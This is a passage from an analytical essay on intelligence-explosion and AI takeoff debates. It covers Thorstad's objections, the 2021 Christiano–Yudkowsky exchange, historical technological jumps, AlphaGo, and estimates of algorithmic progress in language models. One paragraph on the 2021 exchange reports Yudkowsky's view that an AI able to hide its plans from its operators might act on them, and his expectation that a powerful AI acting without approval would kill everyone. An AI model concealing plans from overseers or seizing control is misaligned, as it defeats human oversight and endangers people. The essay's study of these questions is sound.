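Economists have a way to measure research productivity in some fields. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb define it as a field's percentage growth divided by the number of researchers producing that growth. They estimate the number of researchers from research spending and wages. They studied computer chips, crops, medicine and a large set of companies, and found research productivity falling almost everywhere. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but only because the industry put in more and more research. According to *Against the singularity hypothesis*, which uses their figures, research productivity for chips fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014.

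El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argues that if AI were improving itself, each improvement should take less and less effort. He finds the opposite, since spending on AI research rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the best models' yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. The smaller gains are weak evidence against an explosion, because MMLU scores cannot exceed 100 points and gains had to shrink as models approached that limit.

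The argument would fail even with a better measure. Humans led this research, so the figures are weak evidence of what would happen once AI did it. And even if each improvement takes more work than the last, an explosion can still happen as long as the work required grows more slowly than the workforce that the improvements supply.

At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21.5 times between 1971 and 2014. The research needed for a doubling rose eighteen-fold over that period, or about 14 percent from each doubling to the next. If chips did all the research on chips, and twice as many transistors meant twice as many researchers, then after every doubling twice the workforce would have only 14 percent more work to do for the next one. If the researchers never duplicated one another's work, each doubling would take less than three fifths as long as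 the last. With duplication, progress would still speed up, but less sharply.

Crops give the opposite result to chips. *Against the singularity hypothesis* cites a study in which developed countries' spending on agricultural research rose by over 60 percent between 1971 and 1991, while the growth of yields fell by 15 percent. Research productivity therefore fell by nearly half, a far smaller drop than for chips, but yields also grew far less. If yields rose by about 2 percent a year, they gained only about half over the 20 years, and at that rate of decline each doubling would take about three times as much research as the last. Progress would therefore slow down even if each doubling of yields also doubled the number of researchers.

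| | Chips, 1971–2014 | Crops, 1971–1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in research productivity | eighteen-fold | nearly twofold |
| Growth in output | about 3 million-fold | about 1.5-fold (assumed) |
| Research for each doubling, compared with the last | 1.14 times | about 3 times |
| Returns to research effort, r | about 5 | about 0.6 |
| Progress if the output did the research | speeds up | slows down |

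The dividing line is a factor of two, or r = 1. A fall in research productivity therefore means little unless it is compared with the growth in the field's output. Counted in doublings, chips fit Chollet's pattern of steady progress from exponentially growing effort, yet they are the case in which the feedback would accelerate.

None of this is a forecast for chips, since transistors cannot build the factories that make them. Neither row of figures gives r for AI software, which several groups have since tried to estimate.

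### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) is the fullest philosophical statement of the objection. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but disputes what the hypothesis says will happen next. As he states it, the general intelligence of self-improving machines will grow at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person, bringing a fundamental break in human history.

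Thorstad puts most weight on the objection that an intelligence explosion requires growth to last. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a famous 1960 model predicted that it would reach infinity by 2026. That year is almost over, and the population is a little over eight billion. Fast early growth is poor evidence that growth will continue to a thousandfold or more, and Thorstad thinks claims this strong need correspondingly strong evidence.

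Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easiest fish are caught first, however good the angler. He concludes that even a small decline in research productivity would become very large when compounded over many rounds of self-improvement. But the workforce compounds too. At the rate of decline for chips, the research needed for a doubling would rise less than fourfold over ten doublings, while the workforce would grow 1,024-fold if the output itself did the research. Thorstad notes that some models of an explosion, including one by Tom Davidson, already assume diminishing research productivity. Those models are also the best answer to this part of his case, because they can show whether the number of researchers grows faster than the difficulty of finding ideas.

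Bottlenecks are a separate problem. If nine tenths of an algorithm's work becomes instantaneous and the rest takes as long as before, the algorithm runs only ten times as fast. Thorstad suspects that algorithms, too, may be nearing the best achievable performance, though he gives no evidence for this. The physical limits he describes mostly concern chips: the smallest transistors are only about ten atoms across, dense circuits overheat, and new factories cost billions of dollars. These limits would slow an intelligence explosion that needed better hardware, but a software intelligence explosion would not need it, at least at first.

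His last argument is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the hardware behind it. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but hardly anyone would say computers became 33 million times as intelligent. This is a good argument against inferring intelligence from hardware growth. It is a weaker argument against models that count researchers, because twice the computing power can run twice as many copies of an AI even if no copy becomes more intelligent. Those copies would still have to find ways to build a more intelligent one.

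Thorstad's criticism of Chalmers is persuasive. Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis by comparing Turing with an average person, but Turing worked at the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. Chalmers also confuses intelligence with the ability to design machines, since some of Turing's contemporaries were presumably more intelligent than he was and could not have designed a computer.

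Thorstad's criticism of Bostrom is only half right. Bostrom supposed that computing capacity doubles every 18 months under roughly constant effort, which would mean that recalcitrance falls in proportion as capacity rises. Thorstad correctly objects that the effort was not constant, because the research needed for each doubling rose eighteen-fold, but he wrongly infers that recalcitrance rose too. Bostrom defined recalcitrance as the effort needed for each further *unit*, not for each doubling. A doubling in 2014 took 18 times as much research as one in 1971 but added about three million times as many transistors, so the effort per transistor fell by a factor of about 165,000. With Thorstad's correction, k for Bostrom's self-improving machine drops from 2 to about 1.8, which is still an explosion. Thorstad's objection succeeds only if intelligence lags far behind hardware, so it depends on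 his argument about slow gains, not on the history of chip research.

### Which objections reach a decisive insight

Bostrom had suggested that one clever software idea might produce superintelligence in a single leap. Thorstad replies that this is possible, but that Bostrom gave no evidence for it and was only restating the hope behind the intelligence explosion hypothesis. The complaint is fair, but it is about the burden of proof, and Thorstad's arguments about growth add little to it. He says that the growing difficulty of finding ideas may not be a severe threat to research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond what people know, and a decisive insight would require only one such advance.

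Such an insight might even open up a new supply of ideas, as Kurzweil expected each new paradigm to do. But the chip industry changed its techniques many times between 1971 and 2014, and its research productivity still fell eighteen-fold, so the ideas these changes opened up did not make up for those already used. An insight large enough to matter would have to be unlike most of those changes.

Allen and Greaves argued that understanding a mind takes more and more specialised pieces of knowledge, a problem they called the complexity brake. If they are right, no single piece will be decisive, much as Hanson argued from Cyc. The success of large language models counts against Allen and Greaves's version of the argument.

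Chollet's point about environments affects how suddenly a new algorithm could raise ability. The algorithm would still have to learn about the world, and the jump in ability would take as long as the learning. In Go, the learning took three days. Nobody knows how long it would take in a subject where the learner has to run experiments.

Bottlenecks can limit the effect of an insight as well as the growth that follows it. If an idea let AI do nine tenths of research work instantly, but people still did the rest at their old pace, research would speed up only tenfold. The physical limits on chips matter mainly later, once a new method uses the full capacity of the chips that companies already own.

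## 2017 to 2021: Sudden jumps or steady progress

Thorstad and the other critics doubted that AI progress could keep speeding up. Paul Christiano thought it probably would, but argued in 2018 that people would see it coming. He proposed a test, quoted in full in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, based on the size of the world economy. World output now grows by about 3 percent a year, which doubles it about every 25 years. A takeoff is slow if output doubles over some four-year period, growing by an average of 19 percent a year, before it first doubles within a single year, and fast if the one-year doubling comes first.

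A slow takeoff in this sense can still be very fast. If world output follows the growth equation with k = 2 and doubles in four years, the next two doublings take two years and one year. Output then has grown eightfold in seven years, and the formula reaches infinity a year later, yet this counts as a slow takeoff. Any smooth curve with k up to 3 passes the test, so the test mainly detects whether the feedback arrives abruptly and gives little information about whether it sustains itself. The post *Continuing the takeoffs debate* notes that even Christiano's gradual takeoff is much faster than any mainstream view. Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

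### Why a worse version usually comes first

Christiano argued that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the best one, and that a slightly worse version of very powerful AI would still have an enormous effect. So before there is AI that can double the economy in a year, there should be AI that can make it grow by half in a year. He thought the weaker AI would probably arrive years before the stronger one.

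Competition strengthens the argument. Suppose a company could spend $10 billion to train an AI that would earn $1 trillion. Six months earlier, $5 billion might have bought a version that would earn $300 billion, and another company would have built that one. The opportunity stays open only if the cheaper version would have earned almost nothing, or if nobody had noticed the opportunity. Christiano expected investors to put hundreds of billions of dollars a year, perhaps trillions, into AI before any takeoff. With that much investment, companies would already have found most of the large, cheap improvements.

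Yudkowsky's comparison of chimpanzees and humans seems to count against this view. Christiano answered that evolution selected chimpanzees for surviving and reproducing as chimpanzees, and hardly at all for science, technology or passing on culture, so simple changes that would have helped with those could go unused for millions of years. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares this to a company that keeps improving its products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When it finally sets one up, sales leap from almost nothing to millions. AI companies want their products to be useful, so they would not overlook such a change for long.

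This is a good reason to think companies will use the improvements they know about, but a weaker reason to think the undiscovered ones are small. The post *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better at accumulating culture?* separates these claims with a thought experiment about breeding monkeys for many generations, always choosing those that seem closest to building a technological civilisation. If Christiano is right, the monkeys' progress should be much smoother than human evolution was. The post leans slightly towards the view that the two would look much the same.

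### Ten sudden jumps in the history of technology

Historical cases can help check whether worse versions come first. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) looked for technologies that had advanced suddenly. Its researchers gathered candidates from their own knowledge, online searches and outside suggestions, then found figures for them, such as the pounds of cotton one person could clean in a day. They measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. In their example, a measure that had been rising by 2 units a year goes from 600 to 800 in five years. That is 100 years of progress in five years, so the jump is 95 years. They called a jump large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to fall plainly outside it.

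They examined 38 trends and found ten events that had caused a large, robust jump:

| Event | What jumped | Size of the jump in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | height of the tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | size of the largest ship | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | the same | 1,335 |
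| Paris Gun, 1918 | greatest height reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | speed across the Atlantic | about 350 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | longest bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

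Few of these jumps came from a decisive insight. According to *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), the *Great Eastern* seems to have been built because the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel thought a gigantic ship would be a good idea. It never filled its holds, and nobody built a bigger ship for about forty years. The Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles up, when the earlier record was about one mile, perhaps because the German army wanted to frighten Parisians and cared little about accuracy. But nuclear weapons and the superconductor did depend on new science, and a new theory of design helped with the bridge.

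Transatlantic flight is more useful for thinking about AI, because a threshold turned steady progress into a jump. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aeroplane flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly as fast as the best ocean liners. If it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. But aeroplanes could not fly that far until 1919, and by then they were about four times as fast as the liners. The transatlantic speed record therefore rose in one day by what aeroplanes had gained gradually over sixteen years, because earlier models could not make the crossing and did not count towards it.

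The size of a jump also depends on how researchers extend the earlier trend. If they assume that naval ships before the *Great Eastern* were growing exponentially, it came about 400 years early. But an accelerating curve fitted the earlier growth better, and against that curve the ship came only 11 or 13 years early. The curve reached infinity in the late 1860s, so the trend could not have continued beyond then. An intelligence explosion might similarly look like a huge jump to someone who expected exponential growth, even if a better-fitting curve would have predicted it.

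Thirty-two percent of the trends had at least one large, robust jump. The average trend had about one such jump per thousand years, or a 1 percent chance of one in any decade, and these jumps accounted for about 14 percent of all the progress. AI Impacts treats the figures as a loose upper bound for technology in general, because its researchers deliberately picked trends that seemed to have jumps. Grace still came to think that large jumps were more common than she had believed, "though still not that common".

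The number of jumps also varied with the kind of measure. Trends in product features, such as ship size, averaged 4.6 jumps of at least ten years, counting the less certain ones, while trends in all other measures averaged 0.7. Nuclear weapons were a vast jump in energy per kilogram but not clearly a jump in destruction per dollar. This fits Christiano's view that progress is smoother in what people are paying for.

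Only two of the 38 trends, computer chess and image recognition, were about AI, and neither contained a jump of ten years or more. In image recognition, the neural network AlexNet won a 2012 contest by a wide margin, but the trend before it covered only two years. The ten-year cut-off is also much too high for this purpose, because a single advance that brought five years of AI progress at the recent pace would fall below it and still change the world a good deal.

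### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

Go became the favourite example of both sides, though neither had it in mind in 2008. AlphaGo, a program built by the AI company DeepMind, beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015, and an improved version beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016. Both versions first learned from human games. They used one neural network to suggest moves and another to judge positions, and also played out fast, partly random games to see who would win. AlphaGo Zero was simpler. DeepMind removed the human games, the random playouts and the hand-made descriptions of the board, and merged the two networks into one (Silver and Hassabis, 2017, *AlphaGo Zero*).

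The program began by playing at random against itself. Before each move, it searched through possible continuations using its network, and the search usually found a better move than the network would have chosen alone. DeepMind then trained the network to imitate the search and to predict the winner, which made the next search stronger. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, reports that after 36 hours the program overtook the version that had beaten Lee. After three days it won a match against that version by 100 games to 0, using 4 of Google's AI chips to its opponent's 48. DeepMind also trained a larger version for 40 days.

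This is a feedback loop, since a better player produces better games to learn from. But the loop improved only the program's play, not its method of learning, and the gains shrank. Within a day and a half, the program went from random moves to the level of the 2016 champion, which was rated 3,739 on the Elo scale. (A player with a 200-point lead wins about three games in four.) The larger version, trained for 40 days, finished less than 1,500 points above that level.

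The ratings also show where the big steps came:

| Version | First public result | Chips used to play | Elo rating | Gain per month since the last version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | 176 GPUs | 3,144 | |
| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | 48 TPUs | 3,739 | about 120 |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | 4 TPUs | 4,858 | about 110 |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 4 TPUs | 5,185 | about 36 |

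AlphaGo Zero, the most debated version, was the smallest and slowest step in the series. Master already used the same learning algorithm and network design, but it also trained on human games. Silver and colleagues tested two of the design changes separately. A newer type of network, borrowed from image recognition, added over 600 points, and merging the two networks added around 600 more. Together these gains are about as large as the gap between the Lee version and Master, although the test conditions differed. So even this leap came from at least two ideas and a great deal of hardware.

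The AlphaGo series as a whole broke the trend. Crazy Stone, one of the better earlier programs, had a rating of about 1,900, some 1,200 points below the first AlphaGo. Christiano estimated in 2021 that, after allowing for extra computing power, DeepMind had got about five or six years ahead of the trend. He attributed this to a large, rich laboratory entering a field where individual programmers and small teams had written the earlier programs.

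DeepMind next turned the method into AlphaZero, which learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero outperformed the champion chess program Stockfish after four hours of training and the champion shogi program Elmo after less than two. These times are less startling given that DeepMind used 5,000 chips just to generate the practice games. Four hours of training therefore took about 20,000 chip-hours, equivalent to more than two years on one chip.

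AlphaZero's lead varied a lot between games. In chess, it won 28 games against Stockfish, drew 72 and lost none, a lead of about 100 Elo points. In shogi, it won 90 games against Elmo, drew 2 and lost 8, a lead of about 400. In Go, it beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40. The improvement over earlier methods was smallest in chess, where programmers had spent decades on the details, and largest in Go, where they had made the least progress. Christiano's argument predicts this pattern, but part of the difference may come from the scoring, because frequent draws narrow rating gaps in chess.

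In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky stressed that one laboratory had pulled far ahead and that Go programs had gone from losing to professionals to far surpassing them in two years. None of the programs had redesigned itself, so he concluded that "you don't even need self-improvement to get things that look like FOOM". He admitted that he would have lost money betting against such fast progress, since reality had turned out more extreme than his own position. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) calls AlphaZero the first program to show that a game-playing system could be both general and strong.

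Go is a good example of a small field that one well-funded team transformed in two years, but it is much weaker evidence about whether that could happen in a crowded field.

### The 2021 exchange

In September 2021 Yudkowsky went through Christiano's argument point by point, and the two then debated it for hours in an online chat. Yudkowsky accepted that worse versions usually come first, and gave the example of a nuclear pile that fell just short of a chain reaction an hour before the one that worked. But he disputed that a version with 95 percent of the technology would have anything like 95 percent of the effect, or even 10 percent. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* quotes him as saying that no cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin had 95 percent of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

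He gave several reasons. A design may need twenty ideas to work and be nearly useless with only nineteen. Feedback has a threshold, as the chain reaction in Fermi's pile did. The world also has thresholds. He argued that an AI that could hide 95 percent of its plans from its operators would have reason to behave well, while one that could hide everything might act on those plans, so a small gain in ability would look from outside like a complete change of character.

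*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates how steady progress can look sudden, using an AI whose IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. In the year it goes from about 5 to 15, it gets a paper in a minor journal. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, it transforms society. Progress was steady on a logarithmic scale, but nobody was using that scale at the time.

Yudkowsky also thought people should not rely on the economy for a warning. Designing a vaccine can take a day, but getting permission to sell it takes far longer, and he expected regulators to similarly delay self-driving cars and much else. He therefore thought moderately powerful AI would barely affect world output. He expected growth to stay near 5 percent a year until a much more powerful AI, which could act without anyone's approval, killed everyone.

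Christiano replied that his argument was about research, not vaccines. He said that years before an AI could multiply its own abilities in a day, another would have been able to do it in a month, and that earlier system would have started the takeoff. Before that, AI would have doubled the speed of the whole field, perhaps over a year, then again over six months, then again over three. He accepted that a single project often improves suddenly when it adopts a trick it was missing, but thought this rarely happens to the best system in the world, because its builders have already used the easy tricks.

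That reply works if the builders of the best system are working on the right approach, and Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about whether they would be. Yudkowsky thought somebody could spend $1 billion on the path that leads to superintelligence before anyone else had spent $100 million on it, though the rest of the industry might be investing enormous sums in related work. He pointed out that many companies were paying for better software in 2015, but no other team as large as AlphaGo's was building a system like it. Christiano thought that by the time such AI was possible, people would have tried every promising direction on a large scale. Neither could show that he was right about future investors.

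Christiano kept offering forecasts to settle the dispute, and he fairly complained that Yudkowsky's view seemed to rule out very little before the end of the world. When they discussed Codex, a programming model that OpenAI had just released, Christiano guessed that it would quickly earn up to $10 million a year and then double its income annually. Yudkowsky said he would not be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years or made a massive leap within two.

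### From GPT-3 to 2026

AI programming tools then grew much faster than Christiano had guessed. Five doublings from $10 million would have brought revenue to $320 million, but by 2026 such tools were earning billions of dollars a year. They still developed roughly as he had described, over many releases from several competing companies. Early versions finished a line of code, later ones wrote whole functions, and still later ones took on entire projects.

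Yudkowsky did better than Christiano on one forecast they both made in 2021. Christiano gave AI an 8 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16 percent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. The result favours Yudkowsky by a factor of about two, which is only modest evidence, since both had thought it unlikely.

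Christiano's view looks weaker when tested against economic growth than against progress in the technology. World output is still growing at about 3 percent a year even though AI has become far more capable since 2021, much as Yudkowsky expected. If growth jumped to 19 percent at the start of 2027 and stayed there, the first four-year doubling would end only in late 2030. Anyone who expects superintelligence to bring a one-year doubling before then is predicting a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition, even if each model is only slightly better than the last. Christiano acknowledged in 2021 that an upheaval as early as 2025 would prove his prediction wrong. His test measures only world output, which need not rise gradually even when AI improves gradually.

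Investment has moved most of the way towards what Christiano described, with companies now spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI. Competition has not removed every advantage, though. Christiano expected rivals to erode Nvidia's high markup on AI chips, but a few years later Nvidia was the most valuable company in the world.

Nearly all this money is going into one paradigm, where a leap like AlphaGo's has become hard to imagine because so many well-funded teams are trying every variation they can think of. When DeepMind worked on Go in 2015, it had few competitors, and large improvements were still untried. Those conditions are more likely to exist in approaches that the big companies have mostly left alone.

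## 2024 to 2026: Measuring what single algorithmic ideas contributed

In 2008 Yudkowsky and Hanson could only guess how much the biggest ideas in AI would contribute. Researchers who study large language models now measure an idea by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it reduces the compute needed to reach the same performance. Suppose a company needs 1,000 chip-days to train a model to a certain test score. If a new method reaches that score in 250 chip-days, its gain is 4. The company can save the other 750 chip-days, or use all 1,000 to train a model that would have needed 4,000 with the old method.

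If two ideas don't interfere with each other, their gains multiply. If one makes training four times as efficient and the other makes it twice as efficient, together they make it eight times as efficient. That is three doublings, two from the first idea and one from the second.

### The 22,000-fold estimate

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, gathered results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted a formula in which a model's errors at predicting text fall as the model and its training text grow, and each passing year has the same effect as enlarging both by a fixed percentage. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months (95 percent confidence interval roughly 5 to 14 months). Extrapolating that rate from 2014 to 2023 gives a gain of about 22,000-fold, which later papers quote for 2012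 to 2023. Training compute grew about a million-fold, or about 20 doublings, compared with about 14 doublings from better methods.

Ho and colleagues also estimated the gain from the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. Most earlier language models were recurrent networks, such as the LSTM (long short-term memory), which processes a text one word at a time and carries forward a running summary. A transformer can compare each word with all the earlier ones at once, so chips can process a whole passage in parallel. They put the gain at 7.2, or nearly two years of progress, with a range from 3.3 to 46.

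At threefold progress a year, close to their estimate, a one-off tenfold gain equals about 2.1 years of progress (ln 10 / ln 3). A single idea would need to produce a 59,000-fold gain to equal ten years of progress, the cut-off AI Impacts used for a jump.

The 22,000-fold figure is uncertain, as Ho and colleagues partly acknowledged. They never observed a gain that large, and they could not separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better training text. Their formula also assumes that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. Writing in 2026 for the research group Epoch AI, Ho conceded that correcting this last assumption might make the estimated growth rate up to nine times slower. Ho's best guess still rose to tenfold a year, with an 80 percent range from 2 to 50, once training after the initial phase is included. At that rate, an idea that produced a tenfold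 gain would equal one year of progress.

### Taking a transformer apart

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the 22,000-fold gain through experiments called ablations. They took a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters (the numbers a network learns), swapped one component at a time for an older one, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error.

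| Change from old to new | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Learning-rate schedule (how the size of the training steps changes over time) | under 1.05 |
| Activation function (how each unit responds to its input) | 1.17 |
| Encoding of word positions | 1.44 |
| Optimizer (the rule for adjusting the parameters) | 1.67 |
| Rescaling signals before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 |

None of these changes doubled efficiency, and together they did less than one would expect from the table. Multiplying the separate gains from four changes predicted a 3.55-fold improvement, but the researchers measured only 1.33-fold when they made all four at once. With the move from an LSTM to a transformer included, the measured gain was 7.9-fold, compared with a predicted 21.7-fold. The researchers think an old part works worse in a modern design than in the design it was made for, so replacing parts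 one by one exaggerates what each contributed. Even with generous allowances for improvements they could not test, the total gain came to about 76-fold.

That left a gap of nearly 300-fold. To explain it, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes and compared how quickly they improved with compute. Every model has some error that no amount of training removes. For a training budget C, they found that the rest falls roughly as

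- C^(−0.067) for LSTMs
- C^(−0.093) for transformers

The small difference between the exponents compounds as compute grows. To match a transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or C^1.39. The transformer's advantage therefore grows as C^0.39, so using ten times as much compute makes it about 2.4 times as large. The measured advantage was 7.9-fold at a fairly high error and 29-fold at a lower one. At the compute levels of 2017, it was about 77-fold. An improvement whose gain changes with the amount of compute used is called scale-dependent.

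The other scale-dependent change corrected a rule for dividing a training budget between a larger model and more text. Under the rule, which researchers at OpenAI worked out in 2020, ten times the compute should go into a model 5.4 times as large and only 1.9 times as much text. DeepMind's researchers found in 2022, while developing a model called Chinchilla, that the two should grow about equally. The mistake made little difference until training runs became very large. By the formula that Gundlach and colleagues derived, the gain from switching is only a factor of about 1.2 for a budget of 10^20 arithmetic operations, but 3.7 at their figure for 2023, 1.3 × 10^22.

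Extending all this to 2023 gives a total gain of about 3,360:

| Source of the gain | Gain at 2023 compute | Doublings | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 8.5 | 72% |
| Rebalancing model size and text | 3.7 | 1.9 | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6 | 1.4 | 12% |

So two changes supplied 88 percent of the gain, counted in doublings. The weak point is the extrapolation, because the largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters and the largest LSTM about 20 million, while leading models in 2023 had hundreds of billions. Ho described an earlier version of the study as "heroically extrapolating" across five orders of magnitude. If the gap between the two exponents is 25 percent smaller or larger than measured, the total gain falls to 485-fold or rises to 35,860-fold. In the abstract that Gundlach and colleagues submitted to the 2026 ICML conference, the total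 is 6,930-fold.

The finding that the advantage grows with scale is better supported than any of these totals. Before the MIT experiments, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* that the original transformer was already 20 to 50 times as efficient as its best rivals, based on its translation results. They suspected that this advantage depended on scale, and found that some other techniques made small models worse.

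Mixture-of-experts designs, which divide a network into many parts and use only a few of them for each word, may be a third large change. The table includes a twofold gain from them under "everything else". Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites later studies that put this gain at 7-fold and 20-fold and found that it, too, grows with compute.

### Large ideas that need large computers

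On these figures, progress in language models has been much lumpier than Hanson expected. One idea supplied more than two thirds of the doublings, and dozens of refinements added very little. This is the best evidence so far that a single idea about how to build AI can contribute more than all the others of its decade combined.

But much of the transformer's value arrived over the six years after 2017, as companies bought more chips, so nobody became 352 times as efficient in 2017 itself. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10^16 operations, a tiny amount of computation, all the algorithmic progress of the decade may have produced only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold improvement they credit to hardware over ten years.

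Scale-dependence also means that the measured speed of progress depends partly on the baseline. Suppose developers invented nothing new and only trained larger mixture-of-experts transformers every year. The efficiency of their models would grow by about 63 percent a year compared with an LSTM, but would stay at twice that of an ordinary transformer, assuming that the gain from mixture-of-experts is fixed. Estimates like the one from Ho and colleagues can therefore attribute the growing benefit of one old idea to new ones.

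Two readers drew opposite conclusions from this about a software intelligence explosion, in which the stock of chips stays fixed. In the comments on *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, a post about the MIT study, one concluded that such an explosion was unlikely or would be quite slow, because software had improved so little without more hardware. The other replied that if two changes produced nearly all the progress, "who knows what is going to happen after third".

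The first reader is right about small refinements, but the second has a point about large ones. When the transformer was invented, companies had not yet built the data centres it needed, but they could now use those data centres for a new design whose advantage grew with compute. This is Bostrom's overhang again. Forethought illustrates it with numbers by imagining a world in which nobody had discovered the transformer by 2026. Even a badly built transformer might then be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, and a good one 1,000 times.

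In that world, though, people would probably not have kept using the same LSTM. Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, trained 672 models with 80 million to 7 billion parameters to compare ordinary transformers with the xLSTM, a thoroughly redesigned LSTM. The xLSTM reached a lower error for the same compute across a range of almost five orders of magnitude. This suggests that there was more than one way to get most of the transformer's advantage, and a field with several ways to make the same gain is less likely to miss all of them for decades. However, the xLSTM borrows parts of its layout from the transformer, so researchers might not have developed it without one.

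Finding such an idea early is also harder than recognising it later. In a small-scale test, a scale-dependent idea may look like a modest improvement or even a step backwards, and a company has to risk a large training run to find out whether it works at scale. The compute that such experiments need is one of the proposed limits on an intelligence explosion.

### How much of it was data

In 2025 the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress comes from better training data, and Ho now thinks this might be true. Early language models learned from barely sorted web pages. Developers now spend billions of dollars a year to filter the pages heavily, hire experts to write examples, and have other models produce text aimed at the skills they want.

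Steven Byrnes reached a similar view in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). Apart from the transformer itself and the corrected balance between model size and text, Byrnes credits improvements in the core learning algorithm with less than a tenfold gain since 2018. As a check, he used nanochat, a small language model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It matches OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests, but costs about $73 to train instead of $43,000. Byrnes suggested that this 600-fold saving might break down as follows:

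- cheaper hardware, 6-fold
- better data, 8-fold
- better learning algorithms, 5-fold
- software tuned to the chips, 2.5-fold

These are guesses that multiply to the right answer, and Byrnes admits he has no experience training language models. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has a great deal. He wrote in 2025 that leading companies regularly find improvements of about 1.2-fold, sometimes 2-fold and occasionally 10-fold, and he guessed that progress was about fourfold a year. Byrnes suspects that Amodei counts some gains twice, for example when engineers restore efficiency that a company lost by connecting more chips.

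Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared the gains from better data with those from better recipes for building a model. They took one published recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on combinations of them, using up to 10^19 operations. They tested the models on ten fairly easy sets of questions, mostly multiple choice. Six years of better data gave a 12-fold gain, and six years of better recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain.

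Multiplying the two gains gives 44, but when Patel and Han changed both together, efficiency rose by only 57 percent a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. In the MIT ablations, too, the combined gain was smaller than the product of the separate gains.

This is good evidence about small models, but the balance could be different for large ones. A small model has less capacity to waste on bad text than a large one, which can absorb almost anything, and Patel and Han think data quality may matter less for large models. They also say the main value of better recipes may have been to keep huge training runs from breaking down, which small experiments can't measure. Both recipes were transformers, so the comparison doesn't measure the contribution of the transformer itself, which was the largest idea.

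Ho thinks data and scale-dependence both matter but that neither fully explains the numbers. In the year before Ho wrote, models had improved considerably without much growth in training compute, which fits the data explanation better.

Better data resembles the progress Hanson described. It comes from thousands of decisions about what to include, none of which gives a competitor a decisive lead. It could still contribute to an intelligence explosion, because choosing data involves a lot of trial and error that AI could take over. Patel and Han credit this point to the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt.

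### Training models to reason

Reasoning training is the strongest recent candidate for a single idea with a large effect. Developers have a language model write out long chains of steps on problems with checkable answers, then use reinforcement learning to make the kinds of steps that lead to correct answers more likely. OpenAI released the first such model, o1, in September 2024.

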